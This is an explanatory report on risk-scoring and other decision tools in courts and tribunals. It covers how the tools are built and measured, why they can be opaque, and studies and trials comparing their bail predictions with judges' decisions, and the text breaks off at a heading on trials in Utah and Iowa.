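# Interpretability and oversight of machine-learning decision tools in courts and tribunals

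## What decision tools do in courts and tribunals, and what it means to inspect them

Courts, tribunals and government agencies use software to help decide individual cases. Some programs estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Others sort incoming appeals, check draft rulings for mistakes, or write summaries and drafts. A decision tool is any software whose output informs, drafts or makes a decision in a court, a tribunal or an agency hearing. Its builder is the person or company that designs and trains it. Inspecting a tool means finding out what goes into it, how it turns that into an output, and how often the output is wrong.

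By June 2025 a Council of Europe body had counted 160 AI tools in courts and tribunals around the world, according to *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals*, by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission. Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a 2023 survey in her report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*. Up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines.

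These tools are used in adjudication, in which an official with no stake in a dispute or claim hears it, finds the facts, applies the law to them and gives a binding decision. Much adjudication happens outside courtrooms. The US Social Security Administration, which decides claims for disability benefits, runs the largest adjudication system in the country. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of the agency's judges at roughly 1,500.

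Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone has a right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Fairness includes "equality of arms", meaning that each side has the same procedural rights and can contest the other's evidence. Independence means that nobody else, inside or outside government, steers the decision. Satterthwaite reads the right as requiring a human judge, and she warns that governments and private companies can influence judges through the design of the software those judges use.

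Parties can usually expect reasons as well. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court justice, explains in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that UK public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but that the law usually implies one for judicial and quasi-judicial decisions.

Finally, someone else can review the decision. Someone denied Social Security benefits can ask the agency to reconsider, then request a fresh hearing before a judge, then ask the agency's Appeals Council for review, and then go to federal court. Some reviews are narrower. In UK judicial review, the court considers whether the process was unfair, whether the decision was outside the official's legal powers, and whether no reasonable official could have reached it, but does not reconsider the merits.

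### Scoring, sorting and drafting

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as reoffend or miss a court date. COMPAS, a product of the American company Equivant, gives US courts estimates of a defendant's likelihood of general and violent reoffending. The judge decides whether to follow these estimates (Cofone, 2021, *AI in Judicial Decision-Making*).

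Other tools sort cases or assign them to judges. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system named VICTOR to speed up the first check on whether an appeal is admissible. Satterthwaite repeats an estimate that this check takes a person 44 minutes on average and VICTOR a couple of seconds. The estimate does not measure how often VICTOR sorts appeals correctly. A misfiled case may wait longer, and the parties may have no real way to appeal against a filing decision. In Poland, software that assigns cases to judges once gave 56 cases to one judge in a single draw, and few or none to others.

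Insight, a Social Security tool, checks a judge's draft decision for roughly 30 quality issues, according to Glaze and colleagues. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists it as software that analyses the free text of decisions and alerts the adjudicator before the case moves on. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2019), the agency's auditor, reports that analysts who review judges' decisions on appeal have also used Insight. Using the same tool at both stages is efficient, but the judge and the reviewer could both miss an error that Insight cannot detect.

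Language models are the newest of these tools. They are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text, such as a summary or a draft judgment. Judges in England and Wales can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise long documents, and Singapore has developed a tool that summarises case files for magistrates hearing small claims.

### From past cases to a score

Some decision tools are not trained on data. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* defines an expert system as one that applies if-then rules and a store of knowledge that people have written down. Members of Social Security's Appeals Council built one by hand, a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. An overseer can compare each branch of such a tree with the regulation it is based on.

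A trained model has no rulebook to compare. Its rules come from its training data, the records or text from which the builder derives the model's numbers. Suppose a builder wants to predict missed court dates. She collects records of past defendants who went home to await trial. From each record she takes the inputs, such as age, pending charges and earlier convictions, and the outcome, which is whether the person came to court. Then she picks a form for the calculation. Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

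$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

The $x$'s are the inputs and the $w$'s are the weights. A computer chooses the weights, not the builder. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the resulting probabilities with what happened, and adjusts the weights until the mismatch across all the records is as small as possible. The formula with these fitted weights is the model. The tool puts a new defendant's inputs into the formula and returns a probability, say 0.35.

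A judge with a busy list may see only "high risk" or "low risk", so someone must also choose a threshold, the probability at which the label changes from low to high. No one can determine from the records alone whether 35% is high. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, calls this choice normative because it depends on how many people one is willing to detain needlessly to prevent one missed hearing or one crime.

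In older "actuarial" instruments, researchers fix the form of the calculation in advance, based on theory and earlier studies. Machine learning leaves more of the form to the data. A random forest, for example, combines the results of many branching decision trees that a computer builds from the records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk scores in use are old statistical formulas, although public debate about "AI in sentencing" tends to assume they use machine learning. The Level of Service Inventory, among the most widely used in the world, dates from the 1990s. Outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it computes something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one exception in use, a random forest at Pennsylvania's parole board. Their search was not exhaustive and covered mostly American work from 2010 to 2025, so there may be others.

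Uptake has been slow partly because machine learning has not consistently outperformed the older formulas in studies on crime data. This may be because the data contain so few inputs. Complex models gain most from data such as images, sound or text, where the patterns are less likely to be simple.

### Counting the errors

The figures below are invented. They describe 1,000 defendants, all released to await their hearing, grouped by the probability that a tool assigned them.

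| Predicted chance of missing court | People | Missed court | Came to court | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

With a threshold of 30%, the tool labels 300 people high risk. Of these, 100 missed court (true positives) and 200 came to court (false positives). The tool labels the other 700 people low risk. Of these, 100 missed court (false negatives) and 600 came to court (true negatives).

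Raising the threshold reduces the number of people wrongly flagged but increases the number who miss court without being flagged. At 20%, the tool wrongly flags 440 people who came to court and fails to flag 40 of the 200 who missed it. At 50%, it wrongly flags 60 and fails to flag 160.

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is a poor measure here. With the threshold at 30%, the tool labels 700 of 1,000 people correctly, but a tool that labelled everyone low risk would get 800 right.

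Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the tool ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The person who missed court has the higher score in 87,200 of them, and 39,600 are ties, so the AUC is (87,200 + 19,800) / 160,000, or about 0.67. The invented tool's AUC is fairly typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

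Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual rates. The tool in the table is well calibrated in its first three groups but overstates the risk in the top group, where it predicts 50% and only 40% missed court. The AUC does not measure this error because it depends only on how the tool ranks people. If the builder halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every group's predicted risk would be too low. Judges who read "50%" as a one-in-two chance depend on calibration, but very few validation studies (comparisons of a tool's predictions with what happened, on cases outside its training data) report it.

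### Why a tool may be opaque

These totals don't show how a tool reached one person's score, and an overseer who wants to find out may be unable to. In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of this problem, and Sales applies her distinction to decisions by public bodies.

The first is secrecy. Builders conceal how a tool works to protect their intellectual property. Equivant publishes little about the inner workings of COMPAS, so a defendant cannot check the calculation, even if it is simple. Public authorities can be secretive too. The unpublished source code of Poland's case-assignment system is one of the complaints in a case that a Warsaw court referred to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025.

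Another obstacle is what Burrell calls illiteracy. A judge who has never learned to read code and model files cannot understand them, so publishing them does not help unless somebody explains them. Sales expects that courts will need more expert evidence, perhaps with cross-examination, and that this will be slow and expensive.

The last cause is complexity. Some models involve so many interacting numbers that even experienced engineers with full access cannot follow how the model reached an output. Disclosure and expertise are then not enough, and the only option left is to test the tool from outside, by comparing its outputs with real outcomes or by changing an input and seeing how the output responds.

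The remedy for a tool's opacity depends on its cause. Most risk scores are old formulas, opaque mostly because they are secret and unfamiliar. A court order can require disclosure of the formula, and a competent statistician can explain it. A language model would still be hard to understand after these steps because of its complexity.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation from inputs to output. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial score that adds up points for nine factors. A black-box model uses a calculation that is secret, or too complex for a person to follow even with full access. A separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model's output, for instance that a defendant's age raised the score more than anything else. Such an explanation may be useful, but it comes from a second calculation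 and can misdescribe the model's own.

Judges already face this problem with human officials. When a public body was required to give reasons at the time of its decision, UK courts do not ordinarily let it change or add to them later, because even an honest official may tailor the new reasons to the legal challenge. Sales would be somewhat more lenient with automated systems, which often cannot produce reasons at the time of the decision, but he would still have courts examine later reasons carefully, especially where the responsible official cannot explain the output.

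A good track record can be enough to justify an agency's decision to adopt a tool, just as an inspector who relies on a thermometer has to show that it reads correctly but doesn't have to explain its physics. That record is less useful to a defendant with a high score who wants to know whether somebody else's conviction got into the file. An AUC of 0.67 measures how well the tool ranks people across many cases, not whether the information about this defendant is correct.

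### Who inspects, and what they need to know

A judge who uses a decision tool must decide how much weight to give it. Cofone describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely on it too little after seeing it make a mistake. To avoid both, a judge needs to know which outcome the tool predicts, how often it is wrong about people like the one in court, and which facts it already takes into account. A judge who does not know that a score includes earlier convictions may count them twice. Satterthwaite also reports UNESCO's concern that judges will start writing reasons to justify departing from the tool instead of to explain their decisions.

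The affected party first needs to know that a tool was used. Satterthwaite gives the example of police who find a suspect through facial recognition but rely at trial on an ordinary photo identification, so the software never appears in the record and nobody can challenge it. The party then needs to see the inputs, to correct any errors in them, and what UK judges call the "gist" of the factors that count against them, to respond with facts the tool lacks.

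A court on review asks whether the official used the tool lawfully. Sales would have it examine whether the official considered four matters:

- whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the tool performs in live use
- how much weight belongs to facts outside the tool
- how uncertain any causal link is between the inputs and the prediction

UK judicial review is badly equipped to inspect decision tools because it usually runs without oral evidence, experts or orders to disclose documents. Sales makes the strong proposal that courts may have to presume a decision unlawful, and send it back to a human official, when the authority cannot explain how its system works.

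The regulator looks across all the cases, because discrimination by an opaque tool may be invisible in any single decision and show up only as a pattern over a large number of them. To find such patterns, a regulator needs records of inputs, outputs and outcomes that no individual party could assemble. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on data, documentation, human oversight and monitoring for high-risk AI systems. Choosing a regulator for courts is difficult because a ministry that supervises judges' software also gains power over judges. Satterthwaite argues that judiciaries must govern their own use of AI, within whatever general law applies. Judicial councils and judges' associations have begun to write the rules.

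## Finding out whether a tool predicts better than judges do

The argument for giving judges a decision tool usually begins with the judges' own limits. In the 1950s the American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon objected that economists described choice as if people listed every option and worked out the consequences of each. People lack the attention, memory and time for that, so they use shortcuts and settle for an option that seems good enough, which Simon called bounded rationality. A judge with a long list of bail hearings works under these limits. Risk-scoring software adds up the same factors with the same weights in every case, from the first of the day to the last, so its scores do not depend on anyone's attention.

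*Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) sets out and disputes the argument that courts should use AI. Tools in use have errors and biases that can be hard to detect, and a flaw in one tool can affect every case in which a court uses it. People also accept a ruling more readily when they think the procedure was fair, even if they lose, so greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make a decision more acceptable.

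Evidence can show whether a tool predicts better than judges do, though this is a narrower question than whether a court should use the tool. Proof that judges make mistakes doesn't show that a particular tool predicts better, because the tool may make more mistakes.

### How well judges predict

Psychologists test judges mostly with vignettes, short written cases in which the researcher changes one detail and compares the answers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list vignette experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed anchoring, meaning that their estimates shifted towards a number they had just come across. Some studies of real court records suggest the same.

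The experiments also found base-rate neglect, which matters more for estimating risk. The base rate is the share of a whole group that has the outcome. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants will miss court. Sixty of those 100 have no fixed address, and so do 180 of the 900 who will attend. A judge who thinks mainly about how many of those who miss court have no fixed address may guess that a defendant with no fixed address has a 60% risk of missing court. The risk is actually 25%, because only 60 of the 240 defendants with no fixed address will miss court.

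Judges also seem to use fewer facts than they believe. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study of bail by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a two-factor rule best fit the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participants. Under this rule, one fact can settle the decision regardless of the others. Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. Beebe found that judges in American trademark cases appeared to use two factors, although the federal courts' tests list up to thirteen.

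This is weaker evidence of error than it looks. A two-factor rule may reproduce a judge's decisions without describing how the judge thinks, and a prosecutor's recommendation may already reflect the charge and the criminal record. Simple rules can also be surprisingly accurate.

Where a court assigns cases at random, each judge gets a similar mix, so large differences in their results must come from the judges. Studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme differences of this kind. Researchers have also found that after deciding one case one way, a judge can be more likely to decide the next the other way, for reasons unrelated to its merits. This is the gambler's fallacy, in which the judge acts as if strong and weak claims should alternate.

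Random assignment can also separate how judges treat defendants from how defendants differ in risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used it to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York City, including those judges had jailed. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the release decisions.

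### Telling a mistake from a strict judge

Two judges can agree on every defendant's risk and still release different numbers of people. One might detain everyone with at least a 20% chance of missing court, and the other only those with at least a 50% chance. These thresholds, like a tool's, reflect values, so no dataset can show which judge is right. A court that makes both judges follow a tool's threshold is replacing their choice with that of whoever set the tool's threshold, rather than correcting an error.

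A judge is making a mistake if they release people with a 50% risk of missing a hearing and detain people with a 20% risk, with no other reason for treating them differently. Swapping them one for one could prevent missed hearings without detaining more people.

In practice the two can mix. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments and court data in which judges' ideology distorted how they assessed evidence and precedents. Some judges may be strict partly because they overestimate the danger.

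### Why court records do not settle the question

The obvious test is to compare the tool's predictions and the judge's decisions with what defendants went on to do, but that is known only for defendants whom the judge released. Nobody can observe whether a defendant jailed until trial would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Records show whether a defendant would miss court only when the judge releases them, which can badly distort a comparison. In a hypothetical case, a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 40% risk of missing court if released, and exactly 40 of them would. The judge notices things in the courtroom that are not in the file and detains 40 people, of whom 25 would have missed court. Of the 60 released, 15 miss court. The recorded rate is therefore 25%, and the tool appears to overestimate the risk even though it was accurate.

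A researcher can also underestimate the judge by assuming that the 40 detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. That gives 10 missed hearings among them, when the true figure is 25, so much of the detention looks pointless. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when they simulated the effects of a sentencing tool in Virginia, and acknowledged it as a limitation.

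Judges also have aims other than prediction. A judge who imprisons someone with a low risk of reoffending may be punishing a serious crime, so the sentence shouldn't be counted as a bad forecast. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in bail hearings, where the law may direct the judge to consider little besides risk. Much of the best evidence comes from bail hearings in New York City, where the judge mainly had to predict whether the defendant would return to court.

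### What random assignment makes possible

Suppose a court assigns 200 defendants at random to two judges, 100 to each, so their caseloads should be alike. Judge A releases 90 people and Judge B releases 80.

| | Released | Jailed | Missed court after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 10 | 13 |
| Judge B | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| Judge A's releases, cut to 80 by the tool | 80 | 20 | 7 |

Judge A released ten more people than Judge B and had five more missed hearings. If Judge A released everyone Judge B would have released, plus ten others, those ten had about a 50% risk of missing a hearing. The people Judge B released had a risk of only 10%, so the additional defendants Judge B would have detained were the riskier ones. If Judge A had recorded nine missed hearings instead of 13, the extra ten would also have had a 10% risk, and Judge B would have done no better than picking them at random.

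The last row of the table adds the tool. A researcher takes the 90 people whom Judge A released, all of whom have a recorded outcome, and "jails" on paper the ten with the highest scores. Suppose six of those ten had missed court, which leaves seven missed hearings. The number of people jailed now matches Judge B's, with one fewer missed hearing, and the researcher didn't have to guess how anyone jailed by a judge would have behaved.

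This can show what happens when a tool jails some of the people whom a lenient judge released, but not what happens when it releases the ten whom Judge A jailed. All ten might have come to court, or all ten might have missed it, so between 13 and 23 of Judge A's 100 defendants would have missed court if the judge had released everyone. The same range should hold for Judge B's 100. Eight of the people whom Judge B released missed court, so between 5 and 15 of the 20 whom Judge B jailed (25% to 75%) would have missed it too.

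With 100 cases each, differences this large could arise by chance, so real studies need thousands of cases. They also need cases to be assigned to judges in a way that is close to random. In New York City, this holds only among judges who sat in the same courtroom, on the same shift and day of the week, in the same month. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested whether lenient and strict judges in these groups received different kinds of defendants, and concluded that assignment was as good as random.

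### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They started with about 1.46 million cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, and kept 758,027 that involved a decision on pretrial release. Most of the cases they excluded never reached such a decision, for instance because they ended at the first hearing.

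The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates. They used gradient boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors that remain. They then simulated what would have happened if the city had used the model's ranking to decide whom to release. Crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, would have fallen by up to 24.7% with as many people in jail as before. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could not have achieved both reductions in full, because both come from the same improvement in choosing whom to release. The simulated policy also reduced racial disparities.

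The judges systematically gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from the whole range of predicted risk, much as if they had picked them at random, rather than starting with the riskiest.

The researchers trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and this model did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It reproduced how judges usually respond to a given set of recorded facts and left out whatever varied from one hearing to the next. If that variation had mostly reflected insight into individual defendants, removing it should have made the decisions worse.

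The gains rest on assumptions. Whenever the simulation releases someone whom every judge would have jailed, it needs an invented outcome for that person, and the researchers tried several. They also checked whether judges might have been making allowance for a defendant's job or marriage, and the gains survived. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, raises a more basic objection. Comparing one model with all the judges pooled together supports conclusions about their mistakes only if three things hold:

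- A judge's priorities do not change with the defendant's characteristics.
- All judges have the same priorities.
- Private information, the things judges learn that are not in the data, does not vary between judges.

None of these is very plausible. The simulation also assumes that every judge always follows the model, which no court proposes. The percentages are best read as an estimate of how much room for improvement there was.

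### A test that gives judges the benefit of the doubt

Rambachan checks whether any combination of priorities and private information would make a judge's decisions sensible, without assuming what judges want. If no such combination exists, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

Rambachan proves that without further assumptions, the test cannot show that any pattern of decisions is mistaken. A judge might care separately about every recorded detail of a defendant's life, or might have known that each person in jail had been about to flee. Rambachan therefore adds two restrictions. First, the researcher must name the facts that may change how much the judge minds jailing someone, and all other facts may matter only through their effect on risk. Second, random assignment must put an upper limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been, by the same reasoning that produced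 the 75% above.

The test then looks for cases where the judge released riskier defendants while jailing less risky ones. For example, among defendants of the same race and age group, those with high predicted risk whom the judge released might have missed court 45% of the time, while the low-risk ones whom the judge jailed could have missed it at most 30% of the time. Private information cannot excuse this, because the 30% ceiling holds for the people the judge jailed, whatever the judge knew about them. Race is on the list of permitted facts because some judges may be harsher towards one group. That would be discrimination, which the test has to distinguish from misjudging risk.

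Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. They varied the list of permitted facts, using race alone, race with age, race with the seriousness of the charge, or no facts. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of a missed court date. These judges treated people at the low and high ends of risk too much alike.

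The 20% is a minimum, because a judge fails only when no permitted excuse is left, and some of the judges who passed may also have predicted badly. But a judge can fail without misjudging anyone's risk if the list of permitted facts is too short. For example, a defendant who is the only carer of a small child is more likely to miss a hearing, but jailing that defendant also does more harm. A judge who knowingly releases such defendants for the child's sake would look like a poor forecaster in data that contain nothing about children.

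Rambachan also simulated replacing judges with a statistical rule. He rated each policy by a weighted average of missed court dates among released defendants and the share of defendants in jail, and took the worst result the data allowed. When the rule replaced only the decisions at the extremes of risk where judges made systematic mistakes, it never did worse than leaving the judges alone, and did up to 20% better. Replacing the judges entirely had mixed effects, and with some weights it did up to 25% worse.

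That is a much more modest case for tools than the headline figures of Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, although in both studies judges struggled with high-risk defendants. The studies don't independently confirm each other, because both use the same five years of records and Ludwig worked on both. In 2019 New York changed the rules on when judges can set bail, so today's judges may not make the same mistakes.

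### Laboratory contests

In a laboratory, researchers can give people and software the same facts about the same defendants, all with known outcomes. Selective labels therefore don't bias the comparison, and the participants' only aim is to predict correctly.

Dressel and Farid started this line of research with an experiment in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants who had COMPAS scores. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants, who had little or no expertise in criminal justice, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

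Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and changed the conditions. On the original cases they got nearly the same result, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. Their own logistic regression reached 68%. On three other sets of cases, the people did worse than the software.

The gap between COMPAS and the participants was widest where few people reoffended. In one set, police had rearrested only 11% of the defendants for a violent crime. COMPAS was right in 89% of these cases, the same share as someone would get by predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Participants were right in 83% of cases if they learned after each answer whether it was correct, and in 60% if they did not. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

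Ranking people by risk is a fairer test. Lin and colleagues gave participants 15 facts about each person, including employment and substance use, and no feedback. In another set of cases, 9% of the people had returned to prison. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for a random half, 74% for the Level of Service Inventory and 80% for the regression. The gap was narrower in a set with a 29% base rate, with 57% for participants, 62% for the inventory and 66% for the regression. Participants did little or no better with 15 facts than with five, while the regression's ranking improved. That fits the evidence that judges rely on two or three factors however many they have.

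Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute the good performance of Dressel and Farid's participants to the feedback they received after every answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues' participants scored 62% on the same cases without feedback. The base rate probably matters more. In the original cases, 48% of people had reoffended, so someone who ignores base rates and guesses "yes" about half the time loses very little accuracy.

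It is uncertain how far these findings apply to judges. Judges have experience that online participants lack, but they seldom get the feedback they would need to learn from it, since they may never find out what happened to the people they released. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, without the victim statements and lawyers' arguments that a judge has to sift through in a real hearing.

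### What judges see that the data omit

At a hearing, a judge can learn things that no tool knows about and that help predict what a defendant will do, such as whether the defendant shows remorse or has a gang tattoo. The judge may also react to a slouch or a bad tone of voice, which may predict nothing. One way to find out whether hearings help or hurt judges' predictions overall is to look at overrides, the decisions in which a judge departs from a tool's recommendation.

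*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges with an algorithm in bail decisions, using methods designed for selectively observed outcomes. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% are more interesting to anyone designing a tool. The researchers took details missing from the original data from the case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. A model trained with these details predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which were a weak predictor of risk.

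The sample included only 62 judges, so the contrast is suggestive at most. But if the useful private information is something like aggravating circumstances, a clerk can record it and the builder can add it to the tool's inputs.

A simpler tool can also do worse than ordinary judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using data from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, found that its recommendations misclassified more people than judges deciding alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail where it was unnecessary. The model that outperformed New York's judges was much more complex, and researchers had trained it on hundreds of thousands of local cases. Whether an algorithm outperforms judges depends on the algorithm, so a court has to ask about the particular tool it is being offered.

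### What a court should ask for

The comparison should use the exact version of the tool that the court would install, and recent cases from the court's own area that the builder did not use in training. The cases should also be later than any major change in the law. The tool should predict the outcome that the legal test depends on. For example, a rearrest score does not predict whether a defendant will come to court. A language model that drafts judgments may have no outcome to compare, because no later event shows whether a draft was legally correct.

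Next, the court should ask for results at its judges' current detention rate, because a tool that prevents missed hearings by jailing more people may only be stricter, not better at predicting. The builder should report how many missed hearings the tool would prevent if the court jailed the same number of people, and how many fewer people the court could jail without more missed hearings. The comparison should also include a simple method, such as labelling everyone low risk or using only age and earlier missed court dates. If the tool is barely more accurate than the simple method, the court may not need to buy it.

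The builder must also explain how it dealt with people who stayed in jail. A validation study that covers only released defendants can show that a tool ranks those people well, but it does not compare the tool with judges. A court that assigns cases to judges at random can make that comparison from its own records, if it records the judge and the assignment details for every case. Without random assignment, the builder should show how the result changes as the assumed risk of the jailed defendants rises from the rate among similar released people to a much higher one. If the tool's advantage disappears at a plausible value, the builder has not shown that the tool predicts better than the judges.

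An average over all judges and cases can hide where a tool helps and where it does harm. Rambachan's simulations suggest that a tool may help with defendants at the extremes of risk but do harm if it also takes over the remaining cases. The court should therefore ask in which cases the judges did worse than the tool, in which they did better, and what the more successful judges noticed.

Finally, judges and lawyers should list the facts a judge may lawfully weigh apart from risk, such as a defendant's youth or the care of a child, before the statistician opens the data. Otherwise the tool's builder can count a lawful act of mercy as a failed prediction by the judge.

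## Measuring whether judges decide better with the tool's advice

Judges do not have to follow a risk score, so a tool can predict better than they do without improving their decisions. Suppose a judge and a tool disagree in 30 of 100 bail cases, and the tool is right in 18 of the 30. If the judge defers to the tool in ten typical disagreements, she avoids six errors and makes four new ones. If she defers only in ten cases where she was right, she makes ten more errors than she would have without the tool, even though it predicts better than she does. She may also ignore the tool, or already know all the information it provides. Finding out whether the tool improves decisions requires comparing the decisions judges make with it to those they make without it.

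### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, and concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial tool based on nine factors. It scores each arrested person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court, does the same for the risk of a new crime, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation for either a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or cash bail (a deposit paid to get out). A court commissioner, whom the researchers mostly call a judge, makes the decision and may ignore the recommendation.

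In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they came in. Staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them in even-numbered cases, but not in odd-numbered ones. Prosecutors could not influence the number. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the first analyses cover 1,891 cases from its first 12 months, one per person.

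*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including those the judge never saw.

| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

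Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in this trial followed the advice 70% of the time. When judges had not seen the advice, their decisions matched it roughly as often, and seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points.

Random assignment also avoids much of the selective labels problem. A judge can err by releasing someone on a signature who then misses court, or by demanding cash from someone who would have come without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly, but random assignment should give the two groups about the same number of people who would come to court on a signature alone. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the printout, the judge releases 750 on a signature, of whom 200 miss court and 550 come. With it, the judge releases 740, of whom 180 miss court and 560 come. Ten more people who would come on a signature alone were released that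 way, so ten fewer must have faced a needless demand for cash. With 20 fewer missed court dates as well, errors fall by 30, although the total number of needless demands remains unknown. The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which might not hold if a judge warned someone about a high score.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The printout made no statistically significant difference to either kind of error for any of the three outcomes.

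The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool's recommendations had replaced the judge's decisions. In the cases without a printout, the tool would have required cash bail 36.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the judge. Because the outcomes of some of these decisions are unknown, the researchers could calculate only a range for the tool's errors, but even the low end of that range showed more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. The tool generally would not have significantly reduced the number of people wrongly released. For missed court dates, the comparison favoured the judge if one needless demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. Below that, it was inconclusive, and no weighting between 0.01 and 100 favoured the tool. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers had it make the decisions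 using the PSA's inputs.

### Why nothing changed

These were interim results. The final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, covers the whole trial with two years of follow-up. The advice had a modest effect on decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the printout group were arrested for or charged with a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

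Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail decisions seemed to have little effect on what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another.

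If that estimate is right, even perfect advice about bail could lower the rate of new crime by at most about five percentage points. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 945 cases in each group, as in the first analysis, can reliably detect a change of roughly six points in an outcome this common. The early null result was therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. The final report uses more cases and makes a large benefit or harm unlikely.

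The printout may have made decisions more alike. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the interim data, the type and amount of bail varied much less among cases with a printout. A court that wants similar defendants to get similar treatment might value this even if crime stays the same. But consistent decisions can still be too harsh, so the court would also need to know whether the advice makes decisions harsher or more lenient.

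### Trials in Utah and Iowa

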